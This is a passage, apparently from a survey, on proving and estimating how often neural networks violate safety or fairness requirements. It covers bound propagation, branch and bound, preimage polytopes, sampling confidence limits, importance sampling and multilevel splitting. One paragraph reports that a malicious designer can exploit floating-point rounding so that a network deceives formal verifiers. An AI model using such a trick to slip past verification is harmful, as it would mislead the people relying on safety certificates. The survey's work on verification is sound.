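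They also avoided sampling because a sample can estimate an integral well but its derivative badly, which matters for safety training too. For example, the network ReLU(10x − b) with a limit of 0.8, where b = 9 gives the familiar example, has a violation proportion of 1 − (b + 0.8)/10, so raising b by 0.1 removes one percentage point of violations. On a fixed set of sampled inputs, however, a very small change in b almost never moves an input across the limit, so the sampled proportion has a derivative of 0 no matter how large the sample is. Reducing violations by following the gradient of this proportion therefore requires the exact boundary or a smooth substitute for it.

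### Counting in binarized networks

Binarized networks allow a different kind of counting, based on logical formulas. Each neuron fires exactly when enough of its inputs agree with its weights, and this condition can be written as a logical formula without rounding. Baluta and colleagues translated whole networks into such formulas and passed them to an approximate counter, which adds random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions, counts the rest, and scales the number back up. The translation is exact, so the only error comes from the count. Given the tool's factor of 1.8, if it reports 561 bad inputs, the true number probably lies between 312 and 1,010. Unlike the error of plain sampling, this factor does not get worse when violations are rare. Boetius and colleagues class the method as "probably sound" because its answer can be wrong with a known small probability. An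 exact counter would remove that doubt but take longer.

### Bounding the output on a box

Most proved bounds on integrals start with the easier problem of bounding the output over one box of inputs. The simplest tool is interval arithmetic, which the control proofs also use. For the example network ReLU(10x − 9), inputs from 0.5 to 1 give values from −4 to 1 before the ReLU and from 0 to 1 after it.

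These ranges can be much too wide when several neurons depend on the same input. For example, in the steep ramp ReLU(1000x − 980) − ReLU(1000x − 981), the first neuron outputs 0 to 20 and the second 0 to 19 when x is between 0.98 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as if they varied independently, so it bounds their difference between −19 and 20, although the true range is 0 to 1.

Newer tools therefore carry straight-line bounds through the network instead of plain ranges. CROWN, the best known of these methods, replaces each neuron that might be on or off with two lines. If the value z before the ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

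αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any slope α between 0 and 1. On the ramp, the first neuron is always active, so it needs no approximation. For the second, z runs from −1 to 19, and the two lines are z (taking α = 1) and 0.95(z + 1). Subtracting them from the first neuron's output makes most of the dependence on x cancel, and the bounds on the difference come out as exactly 0 and 1.

### Branch and bound

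Boetius and colleagues turn bounds on boxes into bounds on probabilities. For a violation proportion, their algorithm keeps a lower limit, which starts at 0, an upper limit, which starts at 1, and a list of undecided boxes, which starts with the whole region. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Bound the output on each of them, for instance with CROWN.
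3. If every input in a box violates the requirement, add the box's probability to the lower limit. If every input satisfies it, subtract the probability from the upper limit.
4. Cut each remaining box in two and return the halves to the list.

On the example network with a limit of 0.8, the first halving produces a box from 0 to 0.5, where the output is always 0, and a box from 0.5 to 1, which is still undecided. The upper bound on the share of violating inputs therefore drops to 50%. Each of the next four halvings also settles the left half. The sixth produces the first box where every input is a violation.

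| Halvings | Undecided inputs | Proved lower limit | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.96875 to 1 | 0% | 3.125% |
| 6 | 0.96875 to 0.984375 | 1.5625% | 3.125% |
| 7 | 0.97656 to 0.98438 | 1.5625% | 2.344% |
| 8 | 0.97656 to 0.98047 | 1.953% | 2.344% |

The true proportion, 2%, lies between the limits in every row, and stopping at any point gives a valid answer. Five halvings are enough to prove that the network meets a requirement of at most 5% violations among inputs.

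For demographic parity, the algorithm runs once for each of the four probabilities and combines the results with interval arithmetic. In the earlier example, approved people from the disadvantaged group made up 12% of the population and approved people from the advantaged group made up 24%, while the groups themselves made up 40% and 60%. Suppose the group sizes are known exactly and the algorithm has shown that the two approval figures lie between 11.5% and 12.5% and between 23.5% and 24.5%. The ratio of approval rates is then at most (0.125 × 0.6)/(0.4 × 0.235), or 0.798. This is below the required 0.8, so the network provably fails and the algorithm can stop without computing the probabilities more precisely.

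Boetius and colleagues proved that the algorithm always determines whether the requirement holds, with two exceptions. If the ratio is exactly 0.8, the bounds keep approaching it without ever giving an answer. The same can happen if inputs exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating have positive probability. Making the requirement very slightly stricter avoids both problems.

The choice of which input to cut also matters. Always cutting the longest side guarantees progress. Boetius and colleagues got the best speed when they tried a cut along each input, estimated its benefit with interval arithmetic and chose the best. Their proof does not cover this rule, because it might never cut along some input. Cutting the longest side at every k-th cut restores the guarantee at a similar speed.

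### Results on aircraft and census data

The main result is a mean of 21 seconds per problem on an ACAS Xu network, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool that divides the input region into polytopes. Each problem asks how often the network gives a particular steering decision near a reference input. SpaceScanner's code is not public, so its time is the one its developers reported, using a more powerful computer and different reference inputs. These differences do not easily explain a roughly hundredfold gap. Only two of the five inputs varied, by up to 5% of their range in each direction, which makes these problems much easier than the network's size suggests.

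In the comparison with FairSquare, a tool for proving fairness, both programs ran on the same computer. FairSquare also divides the input space into boxes, but it uses a general-purpose logic solver to refine them. On problems that both tools solved, the new algorithm took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare, and it solved four more problems within the 15-minute limit. The networks tested have two or three inputs and a single hidden layer of one or two neurons, so these results are weak evidence about performance on larger networks.

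A harder test varied all five inputs of ACAS Xu networks and measured how often the networks violate a standard safety requirement when inputs are drawn uniformly. ProVe_SLR, a successor to the exact counter of Marzari and colleagues, computed the exact proportions. Finitely many boxes cannot fill a region with a slanted edge, so "exact" presumably means exact down to some smallest box. The last column gives upper limits that hold with 99.9% confidence, computed by the sampling tool ε-ProVe.

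| Network | Exact value and time | Proved limits after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | ε-ProVe limit and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 3.61%, 65 s |
| N4,9 | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.73%, 20 s |
| N5,8 | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 4.52%, 57 s |

For N4,3 and N5,8, the proved upper bound after 10 seconds was, surprisingly, lower than the one ε-ProVe produced by sampling in about a minute. In a wider comparison, however, the proved bounds were both tighter and faster to compute in only 13 of 36 cases.

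Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome, a set of fairness problems based on US census data, to find where their branch-and-bound method fails. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from between one and eight facts, such as sex, age and education. The number of possible people grows from 38,000 with four facts to 2.4 billion with eight. Running the network on every possible person was faster than branch and bound for up to three facts, but slower beyond that. Branch and bound solved the seven-fact problem in less than 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

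The network in the eight-fact problem has only ten hidden neurons, and the experiment used an old desktop computer without a graphics processor. Modern hardware could probably run a network this small on all 2.4 billion inputs within an hour. But faster hardware would raise the limit by a few facts at most, because each added fact multiplies the number of possible people.

Making the network larger hardly affected the running time. With four facts, the algorithm handled 10,000 neurons in one layer and ten layers of ten neurons equally well. But the larger networks predicted income no better than the small one, so their boundaries between "yes" and "no" may have been just as simple. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a network that has to be large to predict well.

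### Polytopes instead of boxes

A box that contains both satisfying and violating inputs contributes nothing to either limit until the algorithm splits it, even though the linear bounds that CROWN computes already show which part of the box is safe. *PREMAP*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses these bounds to approximate a preimage with non-overlapping polytopes. Wherever a linear lower bound on a score is positive, the score is positive too, so the inputs where the bound is positive form a polytope inside the preimage. Linear upper bounds give polytopes that together contain the whole preimage.

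In the example network, the value before the ReLU runs from −9 to 1 over the whole interval, and the upper line is x. The output is therefore at most x, so every input up to 0.8 satisfies the limit. The lower line is 10x − 9, so every input above 0.98 violates it. Before any halving, then, the violation proportion is known to lie between 2% and 20%. Three halvings reduce the upper bound to 2.5%. After a fourth, the answer is exactly 2%, because the neuron is active throughout the remaining box and both lines coincide with the network. With boxes alone, a gap remains even after eight halvings.

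PREMAP adjusts the slopes α to make the safe polytopes as large as possible, and cuts the region where the approximation is worst. It can cut along an input, as branch and bound does, or split on a hidden neuron by treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. Splitting on neurons works better for images, where halving each of hundreds of pixel ranges is infeasible. The table shows how much of the preimage the inner approximation covered. PREMAP stops once coverage reaches a target, which was 90% for the parking network and 75% for the others. The digit network has 784 inputs, and the permitted changes are measured on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1.

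| Network and input region | Polytopes | Share of preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lots, 2 layers of 10 neurons | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Balancing a pole, 2 layers of 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Aircraft-style controller (Dubinsrejoin), 2 layers of 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digits, 6 layers of 100, every pixel within 0.07 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| Digits, every pixel within 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
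| Digits, any change to a central 4 × 4 patch | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |

The last row has the worst result even though only 16 pixels vary. Large changes to a few central pixels leave many neurons that could be on or off, and each one makes the linear bounds looser. For this method, the number of such neurons can matter more than the number of inputs that vary.

Covering 75% of a preimage is impressive for an image network, but it leaves up to a quarter of the correctly handled inputs without a proof, so it doesn't help prove that violations are rare.

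Verdicts on quantitative properties are also less certain than the polytopes themselves, because the verification procedure compares an *estimate* of the polytopes' total volume with the required proportion. Zhang and colleagues point out that they use sampling only to guide the cuts, so it cannot make a polytope wrong, but a verdict based on sampled volumes still carries a confidence level, like any other sampled result. Exact volumes of polytopes take a lot of computation, while the probability of a box is often just a product of one number per input. In one digit example, PREMAP produced two polytopes that covered 100% of the region, up to sampling error, after a leading verifier had failed to reach a verdict. This is good evidence that violations are rare, but it does not prove that none exist.

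### Placing the cuts near the boundary

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, still divide the inputs into boxes but choose the cuts more carefully. They use the term "probabilistic hull" for a box whose sides line up with a Gaussian input distribution, which makes its probability easy to calculate. Their algorithm runs the network on random inputs from an undecided box and keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree, a model that predicts a number through a series of cuts, and divides the box along those cuts. CROWN checks each part. The random inputs affect only where the cuts go, so the final bounds on the probability are still proved.

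The new method was tested on nine ACAS Xu networks with all five inputs varying. Its proved lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through a ReLU network, left gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points after 145 to 747 seconds on CPUs. For network 1-6, the new method proved that the probability of safety is at least 98.5%, compared with 93.4% for ProbStar.

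Although the gaps are narrower, only one of the two bounds is consistently tighter. Li and colleagues' hull method proved a larger share of inputs safe on all nine networks, but ProbStar proved a larger share to be violations on eight of them. On network 1-6, ProbStar proved that at least 0.28% of inputs are violations, while the hull method could not rule out that the network had no violations. A developer who needs an upper limit on failures should therefore prefer the hull method, while an inspector who wants to show that a network breaks its limit might do better with ProbStar.

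Li and colleagues also report that branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine networks. However, they ran a version that always cuts the longest side, rather than the tuned program by Boetius and colleagues. The tuned program narrowed the gap to about 1.6 percentage points within a minute on three ACAS Xu networks, without a graphics processor. The input distributions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the hulls are much faster than the best branch and bound.

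The results are much worse with nine inputs. The test used a rocket-landing controller with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, which was required to correct any sideways tilt. The gaps between the bounds in the four cases were 65, 27, 23 and 8 percentage points. ProbStar's gaps were wider in every case, ranging from 36 to 83 points. These runs took only 13 to 34 seconds and ignored boxes with a probability below 0.1%, so longer runs would narrow the gaps. But the proof for the hardest case gives almost no information, because it leaves about two thirds of the probability undecided.

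### The cost of more inputs

Methods that use boxes need much more work as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the undecided boxes are small cubes along a smooth boundary between satisfying and violating inputs. Halving their sides roughly halves the undecided probability, but it multiplies the number of cubes by 2^(d−1), where d is the number of inputs. Halving the undecided probability therefore takes about 2 times as much work with two inputs, 16 times with five and 256 times with nine.

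The ACAS Xu results fit this estimate fairly well. With five inputs, 60 times as much computation should narrow the gap by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the gaps for N4,3 and N5,8 each shrank by a factor of 2.6. The gap for N4,9 shrank by a factor of 7, perhaps because its violations fill a much smaller region. At the estimated rate, narrowing the gap for N5,8 from 0.6 percentage points (0.006) to 10⁻⁷ would take about 10¹⁹ hours.

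For networks with few inputs, proved bounds are most attractive when violations are rare, which is also when sampling is hardest. A tiny violating region has a tiny boundary, and after proving a large box safe, an algorithm never has to revisit it. If the limit for ReLU(10x − 9) is 0.99999, only one input in a million violates it. Twenty halvings prove that the proportion lies between 0.95 and 1.9 in a million, whereas random sampling would need millions of draws to find even a few violations.

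### Simple input distributions

All of these methods need an input distribution that a formula can describe. Branch and bound has to calculate the probability of any box exactly. It can do this for independent inputs with standard distributions, for mixtures of these, and for Bayesian networks, which describe how variables such as age and education depend on one another. For a Gaussian distribution with correlated inputs, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer before the network to turn independent Gaussian inputs into correlated ones, so the algorithm can work with the independent inputs.

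Nobody has a formula like this for the photographs a car's camera will record. Even where a formula exists, it is usually a model fitted to data. For MiniACSIncome, Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to census records, so a proof of fairness applies to the population that the Bayesian network describes. If the Bayesian network misrepresents how education varies with sex, the proof remains valid, but the neural network could still be unfair to the real population.

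### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Rounding is a last difficulty, and it affects even the smallest networks. The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of additions, which may vary from run to run on parallel hardware.

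Rounding can also affect the verifier's own arithmetic. The program of Boetius and colleagues does not account for rounding errors when it adds up the probabilities of boxes, though they say one could extend it to do so. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

However, more careful arithmetic in the verifier is not enough, because even a perfectly precise verifier would still analyse the ideal real-number network instead of the one that actually runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can correctly bound the ideal network and still fail to bound the running one. They also showed that a malicious designer can make the two behave completely differently, and that this deceived every verifier they tested.

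Rounding should have fairly little effect on a quantitative property of an honestly trained network. If the deployed output never differs from the ideal output by more than δ, any input that violates the limit c in deployment has an ideal output above c − δ. A proved upper bound on the proportion of inputs with ideal outputs above c − δ therefore also bounds the proportion of violations in deployment. For ReLU(10x − 9) and δ = 10⁻⁶, lowering the limit from c to c − δ adds only 10⁻⁷ to the violation proportion.

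The hard part is proving a δ that holds for every order in which the hardware might do the additions. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed output takes much more computation than bounding the ideal one. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as an alternative with a known bound on the rounding error. A small controller could plausibly use fixed-point arithmetic, which would give its developer a δ for the proof.

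## Testing by random sampling

Random sampling works for networks of any size, and for inputs such as photographs whose distribution has no formula, because a developer only has to draw inputs and run the network on them. However, every limit obtained this way has some chance of being wrong.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose n random inputs produce no violation. If the violation proportion is v, the probability of such a clean sample is

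(1 − v)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nv),

which drops to 5% when nv = ln 20, or about 3. So either v is below 3/n, or something has happened that had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians express this by saying that v is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A limit of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million clean draws, and 99.9% confidence takes 6.9 million, however many input variables the network has.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a self-driving car that is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. They say that testing this requires at least 100 million miles of driving. Driving exactly 100 million miles without a crash gives only 63% confidence that the car meets the requirement, and 95% confidence takes 300 million crash-free miles.

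A network also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A network with a true violation proportion of 10⁻⁷, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of producing at least one violation in three million draws. One violation raises the 95% upper confidence limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The developer has to fix n in advance, because extending the sample until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level. If the developer retrains the network on the violations, testing it again on the same inputs proves nothing.

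Estimating a small proportion takes more draws than bounding it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes about 10^(r+2) draws, so a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million.

Hoeffding's inequality covers samples that are not clean, and average outputs too. If n independent results lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their sample average falls short of the true average by t or more is at most

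e^(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 1.5/t².

| Margin or limit | Clean draws needed (95%) | Draws needed by Hoeffding (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples because it has to hold even for results that vary as much as possible, such as a proportion near one half, while a proportion near zero varies very little. The inequality is useful for average outputs. With 10,000 draws from ReLU(10x − 9), the true average is at most 0.012 above the sample average, with 95% confidence. But the inequality requires a known range for the output, because the sample may have missed a narrow region where the output is very large.

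### Testing against a threshold

Requiring a sample with no violations is too strict if the network is allowed to have a few. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that tests whether v is at most a threshold θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it answers "yes" if v ≤ θ and "no" if v > θ + η. It gives no guarantee when v is between those values, so a "yes" only supports the claim that v ≤ θ + η.

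PROVERO needs fewer draws because it tries easy comparisons first. With θ = 10%, η = 0.1%, δ = 1% and a true proportion of 30%, it needs 4,246 draws, compared with 55 million for a standard estimate with the required precision. It handled ImageNet classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units, on which the verifier ERAN timed out.

Part of this saving arises because the 55 million figure comes from a loose formula. At θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, PROVERO used an average of 80,424 draws per image. By the exact binomial formula, 11,000 draws would be enough for the same guarantee, with the test answering "yes" if at most four of them are violations.

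### Finding the safe regions

A proportion does not tell engineers where the violations are. ε-ProVe, which appeared earlier in a timing comparison with branch and bound, looks for safe regions by sampling. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the network on n random inputs from a box.
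2. If they all satisfy the requirement, record the box as safe. If they all violate it, record the box as unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and test both halves, stopping when the sides reach a minimum length ε.

This method works like branch and bound, but it accepts a box as safe when n random samples from it contain no violations, rather than when a bound proves it safe. If violations fill more than a fraction 1 − R of a box, the probability that all n samples miss them is below Rⁿ. Since the tool returns many boxes, n must be large enough for the guarantee to hold for all of them at once. With R = 99.5%, 99.9% overall confidence and up to 10,000 boxes, the formula gives about 3,200 samples per box, and Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. This guarantees, with probability at least 99.9%, that violations fill at most 0.5% of every box returned as safe.

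| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe share found, time | Reference value, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model 2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50%, 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact), 234 min |
| Small model 2_56 | 2 | 251 | 43.69%, 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact), 196 min |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72%, 60.6 s | 67.59% (million draws), 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47%, 26.9 s | 99.25% (million draws), 0.6 s |
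| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 5 | 1 | 100%, 0.4 s | 100% (million draws), 0.5 s |

Plain sampling is clearly better for anyone who only needs the proportion. On ACAS Xu 2.1, ε-ProVe leaves 2.5% of the region outside its safe boxes and allows 0.5% violations inside them, so its upper limit on v is about 3%. A million random samples give an estimate of 0.75% and show with 95% confidence that v is below 0.8%, in much less time. ε-ProVe is useful for learning which parts of the region to block or retrain on.

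It can also return thousands of boxes, which are hard to interpret. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, aim to use fewer. Their method, RF-ProVe, is based on random forests, which are collections of decision trees trained on different random subsets of the data. It labels 20,000 random inputs by whether the network's output has the desired property, and trains shallow trees to separate the two groups. Each leaf of a tree is a box. RF-ProVe takes the leaves that contain only inputs whose outputs have the property, tests each on new random samples, and discards any that fail. The desired property can be safety or violation, so RF-ProVe can also find boxes that contain almost only violations.

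A box passes if n = ln δ / ln R random draws from it all satisfy the property, which means 1,379 draws for δ = 0.1% and R = 99.5%. With these values, a box has less than a 0.1% chance of passing if the property fails on more than 0.5% of it. The table compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, whose regions come with a proof. Each entry gives the number of regions, the estimated share of the target set they cover, and the time.

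| Controller | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

RF-ProVe's boxes had a measured error of 0.3% on all three controllers. Without the fresh samples, the error rose to about 3.5% on the last two, which shows that judging a box by the data that shaped it is misleading. RF-ProVe still has a smaller version of this problem, because it skips the test on fresh samples when a box already contains 1,379 training points.

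The confidence level also applies to each box separately. A forest can produce thousands of candidate boxes, and if many of them are bad, a few will probably pass. Because the boxes may overlap, their union can have a larger share of errors than any single box.

Both papers also prove that the boxes cover a minimum share of the target set, but this minimum is zero in most of the settings tested. If the target set splits into boxes with sides at least k times the minimum length ε, the guaranteed coverage with d inputs is ((k − 2)/k)^d. ε-ProVe's theorem requires ε^d to exceed 1 − R. With R = 99.5% and five inputs, ε must be more than a third of the range, so k is at most 2 and the guaranteed coverage is zero. With 20,000 training points, RF-ProVe's theorem also guarantees zero coverage for three or more inputs. The coverage figures are therefore measurements, and similar coverage isn't guaranteed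 on another network.

### Importance sampling

Three million clean draws are affordable for most networks, but three billion, the number needed for aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, may not be, especially if each draw is a long simulation. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing from a different distribution q that produces violations more often. It corrects for the change by weighting each violation by p(x)/q(x):

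v ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) > c] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q.

The average of this estimate is exactly v, provided q can produce every kind of violation that p can.

For example, ReLU(10x − 9) with a limit of 0.99999 has violations only above x = 0.999999, a proportion of 10⁻⁶. Let q draw half of its inputs uniformly from the whole interval and half from 0.99999 to 1. In this last stretch, q has a density of about 50,000 where p has a density of 1, so each violation gets a weight of 1/50,000. About 5% of the draws are violations. With 1,000 draws, a typical run finds 50 and gives

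50 × (1/50,000) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶,

with a standard error of 14%. Plain sampling would need about 53 million draws to be as precise.

This worked because q was concentrated where the violations were. Suppose we add another neuron, ReLU(2 − 1000x), to the network's output. Inputs below about 0.001 are now violations too, and the true proportion of violations is 0.1%. With the same q, 61% of runs of 1,000 draws contain no input from this second region. These runs still give an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too low, with the same small standard error. The estimate is correct on average only because the other runs give 0.2% or more.

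*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) warns that rare failures lead to underestimates that are extremely hard to detect. Its method trains a neural network to choose q and needs 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The ideal q would draw only violations, in proportion to p. *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions with Tensor Trains* (2026) notes that nobody can use this q directly, because its formula contains the unknown failure probability.

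Uesato and colleagues approximated the ideal q for two simulated agents, one driving a car and one keeping a humanoid body upright. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for them to learn a pattern from its own falls. They therefore trained a predictor on data from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, and used it to favour risky starting positions. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with plain sampling. For the car, it took 750 episodes with this method and 11,000 with plain sampling.

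The method relies on the final agent failing in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old failures and introduces new ones, the predictor gives the new ones little weight and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against missing common failures but not rare ones.

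A good q is harder to find when the network has many inputs. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use an adversarial attack to find inputs where the network fails. They acknowledge that the result depends on how good the attack is, and that the method can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

### Multilevel splitting

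Webb and colleagues chose multilevel splitting for this reason. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < c,

v = P(f > L₁) · P(f > L₂ given f > L₁) · … · P(f > c given the level before).

For ReLU(10x − 9) with a limit of 0.99999, the levels can be 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. Each of the six factors is then 10%, so v = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. A thousand inputs per level are enough to estimate each factor fairly well.

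Drawing inputs that are already above a level is difficult. Webb and colleagues start with 10,000 random inputs and keep the 10% with the highest outputs. The cutoff becomes the next level. They copy these inputs until they have 10,000 again, then give each copy 1,000 small random moves, rejecting any that would take it below the level. Then they repeat. If the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the algorithm stops and returns zero.

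They tested splitting on a collision detector with six inputs and 500 properties. Formal verifiers had shown that 172 of these properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed 8 of the properties with the rarest violations, and took about 3 minutes per property, compared with about 3 seconds for splitting. On an image classifier with about two million weights, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough to compare the two.

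They also tracked a digit classifier during training meant to make it robust to changes of 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to changes of 0.2 improved as well, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. A certificate for changes of 0.3 took too much memory to compute.

The method lacked a limit on the chance of wrongly reporting zero. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, supplied one for a variant that replaces only the input with the lowest output in each round. Each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the region by a random factor whose distribution is known, so one can calculate how many rounds without a violation are needed to conclude, with the desired confidence, that v is below a critical value. With two inputs, a critical value of 10⁻¹⁰ and 99% confidence,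 64 rounds are needed. At 40 moves per round, that is about 2,600 runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a violation.

This is partly too good to be true, because the calculation assumes that every replacement is an independent draw from all inputs above the current level. Random moves from a surviving copy produce such draws only in the limit of infinitely many moves. On 225 ACAS Xu cases, with a critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰, the method certified 9 networks that violated their property.

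Tit and colleagues attribute these errors to a critical value that was still too high. That seems doubtful, because a share of 10⁻⁵⁰ of a five-dimensional region corresponds to a cube whose sides are a ten-billionth of the range, which is finer than single-precision numbers can generally resolve. At least some of the errors more likely occurred because both inputs got stuck in the wrong part of the region. All ten repeat runs gave the same decisions, so repetition would not have exposed the problem.

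Such a trap is easy to construct. Suppose the limit is 0.8, and the output rises to 0.7 on a broad hill but exceeds 0.8 only on a separate narrow spike that fills one hundred-thousandth of the region. About nine times in ten, none of 10,000 initial inputs lands on the spike. The surviving inputs then move up the hill, and if their moves are too short to reach the spike, the estimate shrinks until the algorithm returns zero. A million plain random samples would find about ten violations.

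*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the network's gradients to make the moves more efficient. On a linear test function with a known answer, this helped only modestly at a probability of 10⁻⁶, but clearly at 10⁻¹². Because a linear function has no separate peaks, this test can't show whether gradients help when the violations lie in separate places. Gradients may even make inputs more likely to get trapped, by drawing them toward the nearest local maximum.

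### Random draws and adversarial search

An adversarial search looks for a violation, so the inputs it tests are not a representative sample of the input distribution. A failed search does not bound v or the worst case, because there is no general formula for how likely the search was to succeed.

Uesato and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same agents. The search used the predictor described above to pick the most dangerous of many random starting positions. The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure across five agents of each kind.

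| Agent | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

A simpler search replayed the starting positions that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid agent, it tried all of them and found no failures, because training had fixed those cases but left others. Anyone who relied on this search alone would have overestimated the agent's safety.

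Random testing could not identify the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents because, after 500,000 episodes, 36 of them had never failed. With importance sampling, Uesato and colleagues chose an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

The PROVERO experiments compared random sampling with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest perturbation size at which sampling still certified that about 0.1% or less of the perturbed inputs were violations, and the smallest size at which an attack succeeded. Across 38 networks, the correlation between the two sizes averaged 0.86 for the PGD attack and 0.84 for C&W, another standard attack, though it was as low as 0.39 for individual networks.

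They suggest using the sampled measure to compare the robustness of different networks. But each correlation covers 25 images on one network, so it shows that images that are fragile under sampling also tend to be fragile under attack, and provides little evidence about which networks are fragile. The network that Robey and colleagues trained is a clear counterexample, since it resisted random perturbations better than the adversarially trained network they compared it with but almost always failed under attack.

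A developer can sensibly use both search and random sampling, but has to keep the results separate. Inputs chosen by a search are not random draws from p, so they cannot count towards the three million in a confidence bound. If the search finds a violation and the n random samples contain none, the pointwise property is false, but v is still below 3/n with 95% confidence.

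## Measured failure rates in language models

A language model usually gives different answers to the same prompt, because it draws each token at random from probabilities that it computes. A failure rate can therefore average over prompts, over the answers to one prompt, or over both. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x, and let π(y | x) be the probability that the model answers it with y. Let h(x, y) be 1 if a judge, usually another language model, labels the answer bad, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate of one prompt is

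r(x) = Σ π(y | x) · h(x, y),

summed over all possible answers, and the overall rate is Σ p(x) · r(x), summed over all prompts.

### Prompts, answers or both

Suppose two models have an overall failure rate of 1%. Model A always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 500 times has a 1% chance of seeing a failure from A and a 99% chance of seeing one from B. Testers often set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick its top-ranked token every time, so B might then show no failures.

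Wu and Hilton set the temperature to 0, so their probabilities average over prompts only. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reuses Wu and Hilton's test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and averages over answers, which gives r(x). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also starts from r(x), then predicts its largest values across many prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) averages over prompts for ten open models, and over both prompts and answers for two closed ones.

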